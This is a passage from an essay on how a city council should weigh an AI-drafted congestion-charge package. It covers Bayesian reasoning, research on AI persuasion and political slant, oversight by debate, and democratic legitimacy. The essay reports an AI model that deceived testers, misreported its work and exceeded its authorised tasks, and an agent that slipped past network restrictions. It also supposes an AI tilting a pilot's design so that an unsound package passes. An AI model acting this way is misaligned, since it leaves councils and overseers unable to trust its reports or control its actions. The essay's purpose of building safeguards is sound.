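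The measures may also affect each other. Suppose the road charge alone would cut traffic by 6% and the bus lanes alone by 2%. Together they might cut it by 11%, because drivers who want to avoid the charge now have a decent alternative. But if the charge and higher parking fees would cut traffic by 6% and 4% separately, they might cut it by only 7% together, because they deter many of the same drivers. A council that tested each measure separately and added up the results would underestimate the effect of the first pair and overestimate the effect of the second.

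Zheng and colleagues found an interaction of this kind that few people would have guessed. Raising the tax rate in a high bracket that applied only to the most skilled inhabitant lowered the incomes of the two least skilled. The most skilled inhabitant built fewer houses, so he bought less of the wood and stone that the other two sold.

Four measures can be combined in 16 ways, or 12 if the council leaves out those with a rebate but no charge to rebate. No city can test them all, so it makes sense to pilot the full package, though the result, like the report's forecast, will then apply only to that package.

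### Do officials change their minds?

None of this is much use if councillors ignore the results. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. The mayors sensibly gave more weight to larger studies. They didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, which may or may not be reasonable.

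Some of the mayors also changed their policies. The researchers invited a group of them to a session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap policy with good evidence behind it, and gave them a printed summary to take home. According to Hjort and colleagues, telling mayors about the research made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33% increase, measured 15 to 24 months later, which implies that roughly 40% of the informed towns were sending letters, compared with about 30% of the others. That is a large effect for one session. But few people object to reminder letters, and the mayors had no reason to distrust whoever proposed them.

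Vivalt and Coville studied how people update their beliefs by asking officials, aid staff and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops how well development programmes would work, showing them new results, and asking again. The officials started with higher expectations than the researchers and were more confident in them, although they knew less about the programmes. All three groups changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Together these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule implies, and to give a range that is 31% too narrow. Only 31% of the people eligible at the workshops took part, and they were attending an event about evaluation, so ordinary officials may do worse.

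These biases favour optimism, so they are a risk for councillors who like the package. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment for those who distrust it, but a councillor who wants the plan to fail may well treat bad pilot results as good news and believe them too readily.

People in the study took more account of an estimate's precision when they saw a sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true effect. So the auditor should write "we surveyed 900 households" beside the average, as well as giving a range. Before the pilot starts, each councillor should also write down how likely she thinks the package is to be sound and which result would change her vote.

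## When the system may be steering its reviewers

Reading the congestion package, asking experts about it and piloting it are useful tests only if a sound package is more likely to pass them than an unsound one. That is a less safe assumption when the package comes from an AI system that can make a good case for almost anything. For someone who cares only about whether the package works, this is the strongest reason to count its origin against it.

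Suppose councillors find an ordinary consultant's supporting report convincing for 80% of sound packages and 30% of unsound ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, and should raise a councillor's confidence that a package is sound from 20% to 40%. Now suppose a more skilful AI system writes reports that convince them for 95% of sound packages and 90% of unsound ones. The ratio is only 1.06, so her confidence should rise from 20% to 21%, even if the AI's report feels more convincing than the consultant's. She can ignore who wrote an argument once she has checked every step of it, but not if she merely finds it convincing.

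### Arguing for either side

Some current systems argue for false conclusions about as well as for true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot, which the researchers told to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In an experiment with 814 people and the standard version of GPT-4o, belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

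With Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which the researchers allowed to invent evidence, both effects were larger, between 16 and 25 points. GPT-5.2, by contrast, mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points even when it was supposed to argue in favour. So the problem depends on which system wrote a text and how its developers trained it.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims helped a lot. With that instruction, arguing for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. But the model could still mislead people by making true statements without their context. The city's report could do this too, and every reference would still pass the council's checks. For example, it might correctly cite three cities where traffic fell after a road charge began, but omit that fuel prices doubled there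 in the same year.

The people in these experiments had no time to look anything up, whereas a council has staff and several weeks. Corrections also worked. When a second conversation explained which of GPT-4o's claims were false, participants' belief in the theory dropped slightly below where it had started.

### How persuasive the systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with elite debaters and professional fundraisers. The researchers recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research ten British policy questions, with prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations with members of the public, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but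 didn't close it. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as the fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come from how much the AI wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

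Persuasive systems can also be less accurate. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. But under that instruction, only 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods look like a by-product, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

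Councillors should put their questions to the package's human sponsor and not to the system that wrote it, because GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A length limit on the report removes some of the advantage of volume, although an AI that ties with champion debaters is still formidable. Waiting before the vote helps less than one might hope. In the 2025 study, over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later.

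### Where the steering could come from

A persuasive system does harm only if something points it in the wrong direction. There are three main possibilities, and a council would look for each in a different way:

| Source | What it might look like in the city | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The commissioner or vendor | The package needs cameras that the vendor happens to sell | Read the prompts and the contract, then run the system again with the opposite instruction |
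| A political slant from training | The system undervalues drivers' time however officials word the request | Give the same brief to other systems and to people, and compare what each one gives up |
| Aims that the developers didn't intend | The system's account of its work doesn't match what it did | Keep records that the system can't edit, and compare |

Commissioners can steer a system without meaning to. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests whether models change their answers when the same question is asked in different politically loaded words. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, switched sides in 16.9% of the matched pairs of questions, and closed models did so in 4.2%. An official who asks about a "road charge" may therefore get different advice from one who asks about a "driving tax".

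Warning reviewers about the instructions is an obvious remedy. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests such warnings, including one that told people which side the AI was instructed to argue for. But warnings can also make people discount good arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. It persuaded fewer of the people whom the researchers had first warned about political bias in AI. With a specific warning, such as "officials told the system to argue for a road charge", a councillor at least knows what to check.

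The evidence of political slant is fairly strong, but the size of the slant is hard to measure. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average the models gave pensions about 15%, while the real share is 40–45%. That comparison exaggerates the gap because the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, while the real figures for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing add up to roughly the whole budget without them.

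The differences between the models are more informative, because all four received the same request. For Spain, Claude Sonnet 4 gave pensions 25.6% of the budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion in a budget of $390 billion. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán also cite experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people who talked to a slanted model shifted their budget choices towards its slant, whatever their party.

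Asking several models won't reveal a slant they share. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 political issues and found that all nine leaned the same way on eight. Where the models disagreed, the developer's country sometimes mattered: DeepSeek's answers consistently supported the Chinese government, while most of the others opposed it. It is less clear how far such leanings affect detailed policy work. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tested six models on Romanian bills, points out that earlier measurements relied on abstract political quizzes and came almost entirely from the United States.

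A slant can be a value choice rather than a mistake. If a system gives housing more weight than pensions, councillors can reject that choice and keep the traffic forecasts. But they may not notice the choice if it is hidden in a calculation, for example in the dollar value the system puts on a bus passenger's hour compared with a driver's.

### Aims that nobody intended

Developers train a model partly by rewarding some of its outputs, and what it learns to pursue can differ from what they meant to reward. If a company trained a policy system on whether councils approved its packages, the system could learn to produce packages that pass review whether or not they work, even though nobody at the company wanted that or wrote it into a prompt.

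OpenAI's own tests give some reason to take this seriously. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, didn't accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, so its reports became less reliable as its skill increased.

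These accounts rely on a Wall Street Journal story and don't state how often the model misreported its work. They also concern how it carried out tasks, and none describes a model slanting policy advice towards an aim of its own. Still, OpenAI's admission is more credible than a favourable test would be, because it meant giving up a product launch. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes OpenAI's view that the industry hasn't solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

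The most practical worry for the city is that the system may give a false account of its work. If, according to the report, the system compared 400 packages and chose the best, the council should ask for the computer records of those 400 runs. Without them, the council has only the system's own account as evidence.

### When the system helps design the pilot

Suppose the council lets the AI system, rather than its auditor, propose the roads, months and counter positions for the six-month pilot. The system could make success more likely without falsifying any counts. The pilot compares traffic from the east with traffic from other directions. If the pilot starts in the month a rebuilt bridge reopens in the west, some drivers will move from the eastern roads to the western ones whatever the package does.

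Suppose this does as much damage as the badly timed recession in the earlier example, so that an unsound package passes 60% of the time instead of 20%. The likelihood ratio of a success again falls from 4 to 1.33, and the distrustful councillor ends up about 51% confident instead of 75%.

The pilot also loses most of its value as a guide to voting. With the same gains and losses as before, where a sound package brings $30 million, it is worth this much:

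| | Auditor designs it | AI system designs it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful councillor, $20 million at risk | $6.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Distrustful councillor, $70 million at risk | $2.5 million | Nothing |
| Trusting councillor, $70 million at risk | $9.3 million | $2.4 million |

With $70 million at risk, 51% is still well below the 70% that would justify a yes vote. Even a success can't change the distrustful councillor's vote, so the city would be paying for six months of cameras without giving her any useful information.

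She may not know whether the system tilted the pilot. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance it did, an unsound package passes 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30% of the time. The ratio is then about 2.7, and a success raises her confidence that the package is sound to 67%. So if she is mildly suspicious, she should give the result less weight but not ignore it. Even if she were certain that the system had tilted the pilot, that wouldn't be evidence that the package is bad, since a sound package could have come with the same pilot.

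### Lobbyists argue to win too

Lobbyists, consultancies and government ministries also select their evidence and argue for a conclusion they chose in advance. When a bus company submits a proposal, councils ask what the company stands to gain and have somebody check its figures, rather than rejecting the proposal because the company wrote it. On this view, what matters is how well the proposer can make a bad plan look good, how much it would gain by doing so, and how easily reviewers can check the result. A basic chatbot answering a councillor's neutral question is less worrying than a brilliant consultant who gets a bonus if the plan passes.

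This reply is mostly right. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists ways AI could persuade better than people: it can write many drafts and pick the most persuasive, it never gets tired, and it has no reputation to protect. A rich lobby group with a team of speechwriters can already do some of this, and a company that sells an AI system does have a reputation to protect. These are differences of degree, and a reviewer can ask about each one.

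The comparison is less reassuring when one system advises many governments. Lobbyists usually have opponents, and different cities hire different consultants, so one city can learn from another's mistake. Suppose any adviser has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw in road-charge plans. If five cities use five independent advisers, the chance that all five advisers miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five cities use the same system and get the same analysis, the chance is 30%. Each city might then cite the other four as evidence that the plan is sensible.

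The shared mistakes may also occur where they do the most damage. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) takes policy evaluation cases from published research in economics and social science, and finds that language models systematically fail on the counter-intuitive ones. Transport has many cases like this, such as new roads that soon fill up because they attract more drivers. A consultancy that advised hundreds of cities would create the same risk, but software can reach that scale much faster.

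The reply is weaker when the system is more skilled than its reviewers. Human lobbyists face opponents and officials of roughly their own ability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a package contains a hidden loophole, and that the city's lawyers would find a loophole written by a person 80% of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance of a loophole drops to about 5%. If they could find only 10% of the loopholes that a more capable system writes, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 18%.

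In that situation, a councillor should count "an AI system far better than our lawyers wrote this" as good evidence that the check means little. She would have the same reason to distrust a human lawyer with that ability and those motives, but no council has met such a lawyer, while AI systems keep improving. Her distrust should cover only the parts that need a skilled reader, not the arithmetic.

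### What a council can do about it

The auditor's independent pilot is still the most useful protection, provided that the auditor chooses the roads and counter positions after the package is final and keeps them secret from the system and the officials who run it. Results also need to reach the people who rely on the advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with AI advisers. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Those who didn't see the answers followed the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time. So a council that never publishes how earlier forecasts turned out can't expect its members to learn which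 system to trust. But outside tests can't help with harms that take ten years to appear, and they add no protection if the auditor asks the same AI system to design them.

A council can also commission the best case against the package from a different system or team. In one version of this, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their human judges had no expertise in the ten scientific and technical subjects covered, and about half started with a false belief about their subject. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

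The improvement after debate is encouraging, but these judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the gap between their final scores could be chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after reading the debate added nothing. Debate helped AI judges much less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved slightly, but Claude Sonnet 4 did no better and possibly worse. The council should therefore leave the judging to people and have them write down their views before discussing them.

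*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also finds that debate beats a single adviser, on claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views who ended up wrong, the single adviser raised confidence about twice as much as debate did. But Carro and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. Debate helped when the debaters had read a text the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. Councillors who haven't studied the traffic data are closer to the case where debate helped.

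Debate has another limit for policy. In these experiments one side was always right, but both sides of an argument about a road charge may rely on the same faulty traffic counts. Two AI systems are especially likely to miss the same problems. The opposing team should include people the package would hurt, such as car-park operators or cleaners who drive to work at five in the morning, because they have a reason to look for what both systems missed.

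A council can make every other check easier by asking for a simpler package. Suppose the system offers a complex plan, with charges that change every ten minutes, and a plain one with a single peak charge. The complex plan is forecast to cut traffic by 11.25% and the plain one by 10.5%. The plain plan would remove 300 fewer vehicles, but an engineer could rebuild its forecast in a day, which is probably a good trade for a council that doubts the system. The council gives up more when the best policy really is complicated, and a short report can still mislead by leaving things out.

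Finally, the council can limit what the system is allowed to do. It can ask only for a traffic plan, write the maximum charge into the ordinance, and require a new vote before anyone extends the hours. These limits need technical enforcement, because GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. According to Digital Trends, another of OpenAI's agents used a gap in the company's network restrictions to get around them. A city's network is unlikely to be more secure than OpenAI's, so the system that wrote the package shouldn't run on the same network as the traffic counters.

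## Who may adopt it: objections that accuracy does not answer

Suppose the congestion package has passed every check so far. A councillor might still vote no because she thinks people should make the rules residents live under. Her objection concerns *legitimacy*, the right of a person or body to make decisions that bind others.

### Why knowing best doesn't put anyone in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher Estlund (2007) uses the term *expert/boss fallacy* for the mistake of concluding that people should rule because they know best. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. But a patient's consent, more than the doctor's medical knowledge, gives the doctor the right to operate, and most people have never consented to the government that rules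 them. So a government needs some other basis for its authority, and Estlund denies that expertise alone is enough.

Estlund proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. Many mistaken views qualify, though some, such as the belief that one race may rule the others, do not. Even if the pope knew God's will, Estlund argues, a state couldn't justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine. A resident who doubts that an AI system can identify what is best for her city seems at least as reasonable as those atheists, even if the system is right.

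Estlund does care about the quality of decisions. If only fairness mattered, a city could settle every question by tossing a coin, which costs much less than an election and gives nobody more influence than anyone else. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer who privately thinks the jury got it wrong still mustn't free the convict, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. If juries decided at random, nobody would have much reason to respect their verdicts. On this view, democratic laws bind people because democracy does better than chance and better than any other procedure that all qualified views could accept. A more accurate procedure may exist, but accuracy alone wouldn't give it authority.

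A driver has to pay a road charge that the council properly debated and passed, even if a perfectly fair charge would be a dollar lower. But nobody would have to pay the perfectly fair charge if the company that sells the AI system announced it on its website.

Estlund defended the idea in a debate about giving economists more political power in Cato Unbound (2006), the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine. He argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt the economists, so nobody can expect all citizens to see economists' expertise as a reason to obey. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. In *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that a majority bosses people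 too, and that some bosses can be legitimate.

Caplan has a point about circularity, because Estlund leaves the list of disqualified views open. Whoever writes that list can settle the argument in advance, for example by declaring that only a crank would doubt a well-tested AI system. But Caplan's own answer, to choose whoever knows best, is hard to apply because people disagree about who that is. If two companies each claim that their system knows best, the city needs a way to choose between them that both sides can accept, and Caplan's answer doesn't provide one.

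### Reasons that residents can inspect

A council with every right to decide can still decide in a way that nobody can follow. This is the main worry of Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, a philosophy article from 2016. By *algocracy* he means a system of government organised around computer algorithms, which limit how people can take part in it. He isn't talking about machines that seize power. His argument is short:

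1. A legitimate decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. So that reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each product to any shelf with space. The method wastes less, and the workers know roughly why the company uses it, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way, as useful systems are adopted one at a time. He also thinks people need to know more than a system's general purpose. If a tax agency's software picks people to investigate, those people should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every line of code.

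Danaher doesn't want to ban these systems. They can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and they might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But he doubts that human review fully solves the problem. Either nobody can follow how the system works, or only a few specialists can. In the second case, everyone else has to defer to the specialists, which brings back the rule of experts that Estlund objected to.

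MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises a similar argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar, who thinks that people must be able to know how those in power govern them and to challenge it. For that, decisions must have reasons that people can access. If the city refuses a driver her rebate, "Your income is above the limit in section 4" gives her something to check and dispute, but "You resemble people who made false claims" doesn't, even if 95% of the people who resemble them did make false claims.

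The package does fairly well on this test. Anyone can read an ordinance, and councillors give their reasons for it in public. Nobody can fully inspect how a language model or a lobbyist arrived at a clause, but residents need to know why the council kept it. A system that decided each driver's rebate would do much worse, because the driver would have only the system's output to argue with.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. It adds that an algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards would apply to it with less force. This does little to help a council, because councillors who hand a decision to a program still have duties to residents, even if the program has none.

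### Three ways to use the same system

How strong these objections are depends on what people do with the system's output:

| | It drafts, and the council debates and votes | Officials approve its output as routine | Its output takes effect by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the city | The four-measure package | Monthly changes to the road charge, which an official signs | New charges start at midnight unless the council objects within a week |
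| Who is the boss? | The council | The official on paper, largely the system in practice | The system, within any limits the council has set |
| Can residents take part and follow what happens? | Yes, through hearings and elections | Only if they hear of a change in time | Barely |
| Whose reasons can they inspect? | The councillors' | The official's, if she has any | The system's |

The objection is weak in the first arrangement. The system has no more authority than an intern who drafts a bill, and a resident who dislikes the result knows whom to vote against. People would still make the rules, as the councillor wants.

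However, she should check that the council has a real choice, which requires time to read the package, the power to amend it and at least one alternative. Otherwise the first arrangement can turn into the second without anyone changing the rules. This partly happened in Porto Alegre, where the council unanimously passed a deadline that nobody had chosen.

*Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* gives an example of the second arrangement. In Poland an AI system recommends how to allocate resources to maximise employment, and clerks are supposed to review its recommendations but question fewer than 1% of them. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong and a careful clerk noticed four-fifths of those, she would question at least 4% of the total. So either the system makes far fewer mistakes than that or the clerks aren't looking closely. A supervisor could find out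 which by slipping 50 deliberately bad recommendations into a month's work and counting how many the clerks question. Workload matters too, since a clerk with 400 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate about military drones between a human *in* the loop, who must give the command before the machine acts, and a human *on* the loop, who can only override it. The clerk is formally in the loop, but if she approves everything, residents have no more protection than if she were on it.

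The third arrangement removes most of the remaining choice, because silence now counts as consent and each of the fifteen councillors may assume that another has read this week's changes. Some defaults are still harmless. Traffic lights already change without a vote, and nobody thinks this is tyrannical, because the council chose their purpose, each decision affects people for about a minute, and everyone can see when something goes wrong. A road charge that changes by default is more worrying because it takes money from people and someone has to decide who pays. Residents should also be able to appeal to a person, not just to the system that made the decision.

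### The value choices inside the package

Even in the first arrangement, some of the decisions in a draft are about values. An engineer can predict how long drivers will queue, and a survey can show how much a rebate helps poor households, but deciding how many minutes of queueing the rebate is worth requires a value judgment.

A proposal might raise the rebate for low-income drivers from $300 to $400 a year, which would refund their whole charge. If 5,000 drivers receive it, the city would have to find another $500,000 a year. Some people would also go back to driving at peak hours, and the extra traffic would delay every driver by half a minute per working day, or two hours a year.

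If an hour is worth $15, each low-income driver gains $100 and loses time worth $30, for a net gain of $350,000 across the group. The 30,000 other drivers lose time worth $900,000, and taxpayers lose the $500,000. The larger rebate therefore costs other people four times as much as it gives to low-income drivers.

Whether that is too much depends on how much more a dollar matters to a poor household. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters three times as much to someone with a third of the income. If low-income drivers earn a third as much as everyone else, the larger rebate fails, because three is less than four. But if the system prices an hour at $10, the ratio drops from four to 2.75 and the larger rebate passes. The price of an hour therefore determines the size of the rebate, and a councillor could easily overlook that price in an appendix.

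The package's main claim hides another choice, because it promises only that low-income households will be no worse off *on average*. Here are three possible versions of the package, with the yearly gain or loss per household:

| Version | Cut in peak traffic | Low-income households that drive at peak hours | Other low-income households | Low-income average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 rebate, as proposed | 11.25% | −$80 | +$40 | +$10 |
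| $400 rebate | 10.5% | −$10 | +$40 | +$27.50 |
| No rebate, more buses instead | 13% | −$380 | +$160 | +$25 |

All three versions satisfy the claim, so proving it true doesn't help the council choose between them. The third cuts traffic the most and has nearly the best average, but it takes $380 a year from people who drive to work and can't easily stop. Some councillors will find that unacceptable and others will point out that three times as many poor households gain $160, a disagreement that more expertise wouldn't settle.

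A council can at least disagree openly. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of health resources in Thailand, recommends that systems show people the trade-offs between competing aims instead of combining them into one score. It also warns that better technical performance doesn't automatically make algorithmic government legitimate.

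The city would ask the system to list every price and weight it used, then produce the best package it can find under several other sets of values. One run could price an hour at $10 and another at $15. One could count every dollar equally, and another could count a poor household's dollar three times. Councillors would then debate the versions, amend the one they prefer, and have an engineer redo the forecast.

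The system could still steer councillors through its choice of versions. If it offers one sensible plan between two absurd ones, they will pick the sensible one and feel that they chose it. So councillors should set the weights for the runs themselves, and people who would lose from the package should be able to add their own version.

### The case for giving machines more power

If a system really does make better policy, confining it to drafting has a cost. Each year that a council spends rejecting or watering down good packages, residents sit in traffic and breathe the fumes. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, takes this cost seriously and considers letting AI set policy, on three premises:

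- The first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, and people should judge policies by them.
- Governments should carry out the policies that do best by those values.
- AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas, including complex social and economic problems.

Sætra imagines that a society has found a "magical decision box" that produces policies when people give it goals and limits. In rigorous tests, the box has clearly outperformed human experts and made no major errors that anyone could find, but nobody can work out how it arrives at its policies. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

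He thinks the usual objections don't rule it out. People would still debate and choose their society's values, and more of them might join in, since values are easier to discuss than tax schedules. The rule that computers shouldn't make decisions affecting people's wellbeing would ban brake assistance in cars. Politicians already follow economists whose methods they don't understand, and they could likewise judge the system by its results. If something goes wrong, its makers or a human oversight council could answer for it.

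The argument exposes a weak spot in Estlund's position. Reasonable people can more easily doubt a self-declared expert than a machine with a long, public record of doing exactly what people asked. Such a record could justify a great deal of delegation for narrow tasks with an agreed goal, such as timing traffic lights.

For the congestion package, it is hard to separate values, which people choose, from policies, which the machine finds. "Cut traffic and protect the poor" does not specify what an hour of delay is worth, and people often discover what they value only when they see a particular trade-off. A council that settled its values in January and left the rest to the machine would find out in June that it had omitted the important ones. Sætra himself says that technical issues are also political, which makes the separation hard to maintain.

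Sætra also argues that present governments are opaque too. Danaher had already replied that an existing fault is no reason to accept a worse one. Sætra answers that he claims only an improvement on the present, and would welcome AI that made government more efficient while leaving the rest of political life as it was. But a system that takes over decisions from elected officials also changes political life, because voters can no longer remove whoever makes those decisions.

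Sætra's conclusion is much more cautious than his thought experiment. He requires democratic control of society's goals, backup systems, and people who can step in when the machine fails. He also concedes that putting AI in power means, in a sense, putting its makers in power, and that most of them want to maximise profits. He says his paper is "null and void" until AI can do what the third premise assumes. Success with simulated taxpayers and in a small online game doesn't show that AI can run a city.

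### Governments that already draft with AI

The United Arab Emirates has the boldest official plan for using AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai, announced that the country would use AI to help write its laws. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use it to "regularly suggest updates" and issue legislation up to 70% faster. The AI would be linked to the courts, the public administration and global policy trends. The government has promised to spend more than $3 billion on becoming "AI-native" by 2027.

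Schneier on Security argues that the plan is not really a first and not necessarily terrible. France has trained its own model to help with legislative work, and Ohio began using AI to revise its administrative law in 2020. Jon Husted, the state's lieutenant governor at the time, claims that this removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. The essay doubts that the plan will speed up lawmaking, because drafting rarely holds up a law. Bargaining over its content takes much longer, even when only a few members of royal families are involved.

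It expects a bigger change in complexity, since AI could write separate provisions for thousands of special cases and let whoever directs it get their way in each one. A reader objected in the comments that these provisions would add nothing if the AI applied a general principle faithfully, and only clutter if it applied the principle badly. The reader underrates how much of a regulation consists of working out what a principle means for particular cases, such as the thirty-day deadline for replacing a stolen water meter.

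Using a machine to draft laws affects their legitimacy less in the Emirates than it would elsewhere. Residents don't directly elect legislators, and hereditary rulers have the final word, so the public has little say to lose. Under the plan, residents would also be able to comment on legislation online, which might give them slightly more say if the rulers listen.

In the United States, AI use has spread from individual politicians to whole agencies. McQue reports that in 2023, when this was still a novelty, Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up, as part of an effort to cut regulation by a third. The Trump administration reportedly plans to draft federal transport regulations with Google's Gemini. McQue also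 says the Department of Education uses Vulcan's software, but the company's chief executive denies this in a comment under the article.

Agencies deserve more attention here than Congress does. Nobody elects the officials who write regulations, so if they start approving drafts routinely, there may be no later vote at which someone asks why. The public can comment on proposed federal rules, but that helps only if officials read the comments. Review can fail in legislatures too. Monique Priestley, the Vermont representative, told McQue that staff worry about lobbyists handing a committee AI-written amendments that could become law without a lawyer reviewing them. She didn't know of a case in which this had happened.

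McQue found no regulations that limit the use of AI to write laws or require a person to draft them. The objection is weak when elected people really debate the draft, so a ban on AI drafting would be excessive. Requiring officials to publish their own reasons for each regulation would do more good, and the requirement would apply equally to drafts from lobbyists.

### What people accept, and what is legitimate

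In a 2020 experiment, before chatbots were common, Starke and Lünich asked 572 people about European Union decisions made by politicians, by AI systems, or by both together. Participants thought that politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They saw no difference in the quality of the process or its results between politicians alone and politicians working with AI. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The Italian policymakers who chose between research summaries similarly preferred AI with human experts to AI by itself.

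*Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reports that such attitudes depend partly on people's politics. Averages may therefore be misleading, because one party's voters could be happy with an arrangement that the other party's voters reject.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. A survey measures whether people are content with an arrangement, while legitimacy concerns whether those in control are entitled to decide. An arrangement can have either without the other. Residents may hate a road charge that the council passed properly, and they still have to pay it. They may also be content with a system that sets the charge by default, because they have never heard of it or because it charges other people.

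Under Estlund's test, legitimacy depends on what people with qualified views *could* accept, so a poll showing that most people like the system doesn't override a reasonable minority's objection.

If 80% of residents say in a survey that they would let the system adjust the charge, councillors have a good reason to consider an ordinance delegating that power to it, with a maximum charge, published reasons for each change, and an expiry date. Until they pass one, the system has no authority to set the charge, however popular it is.
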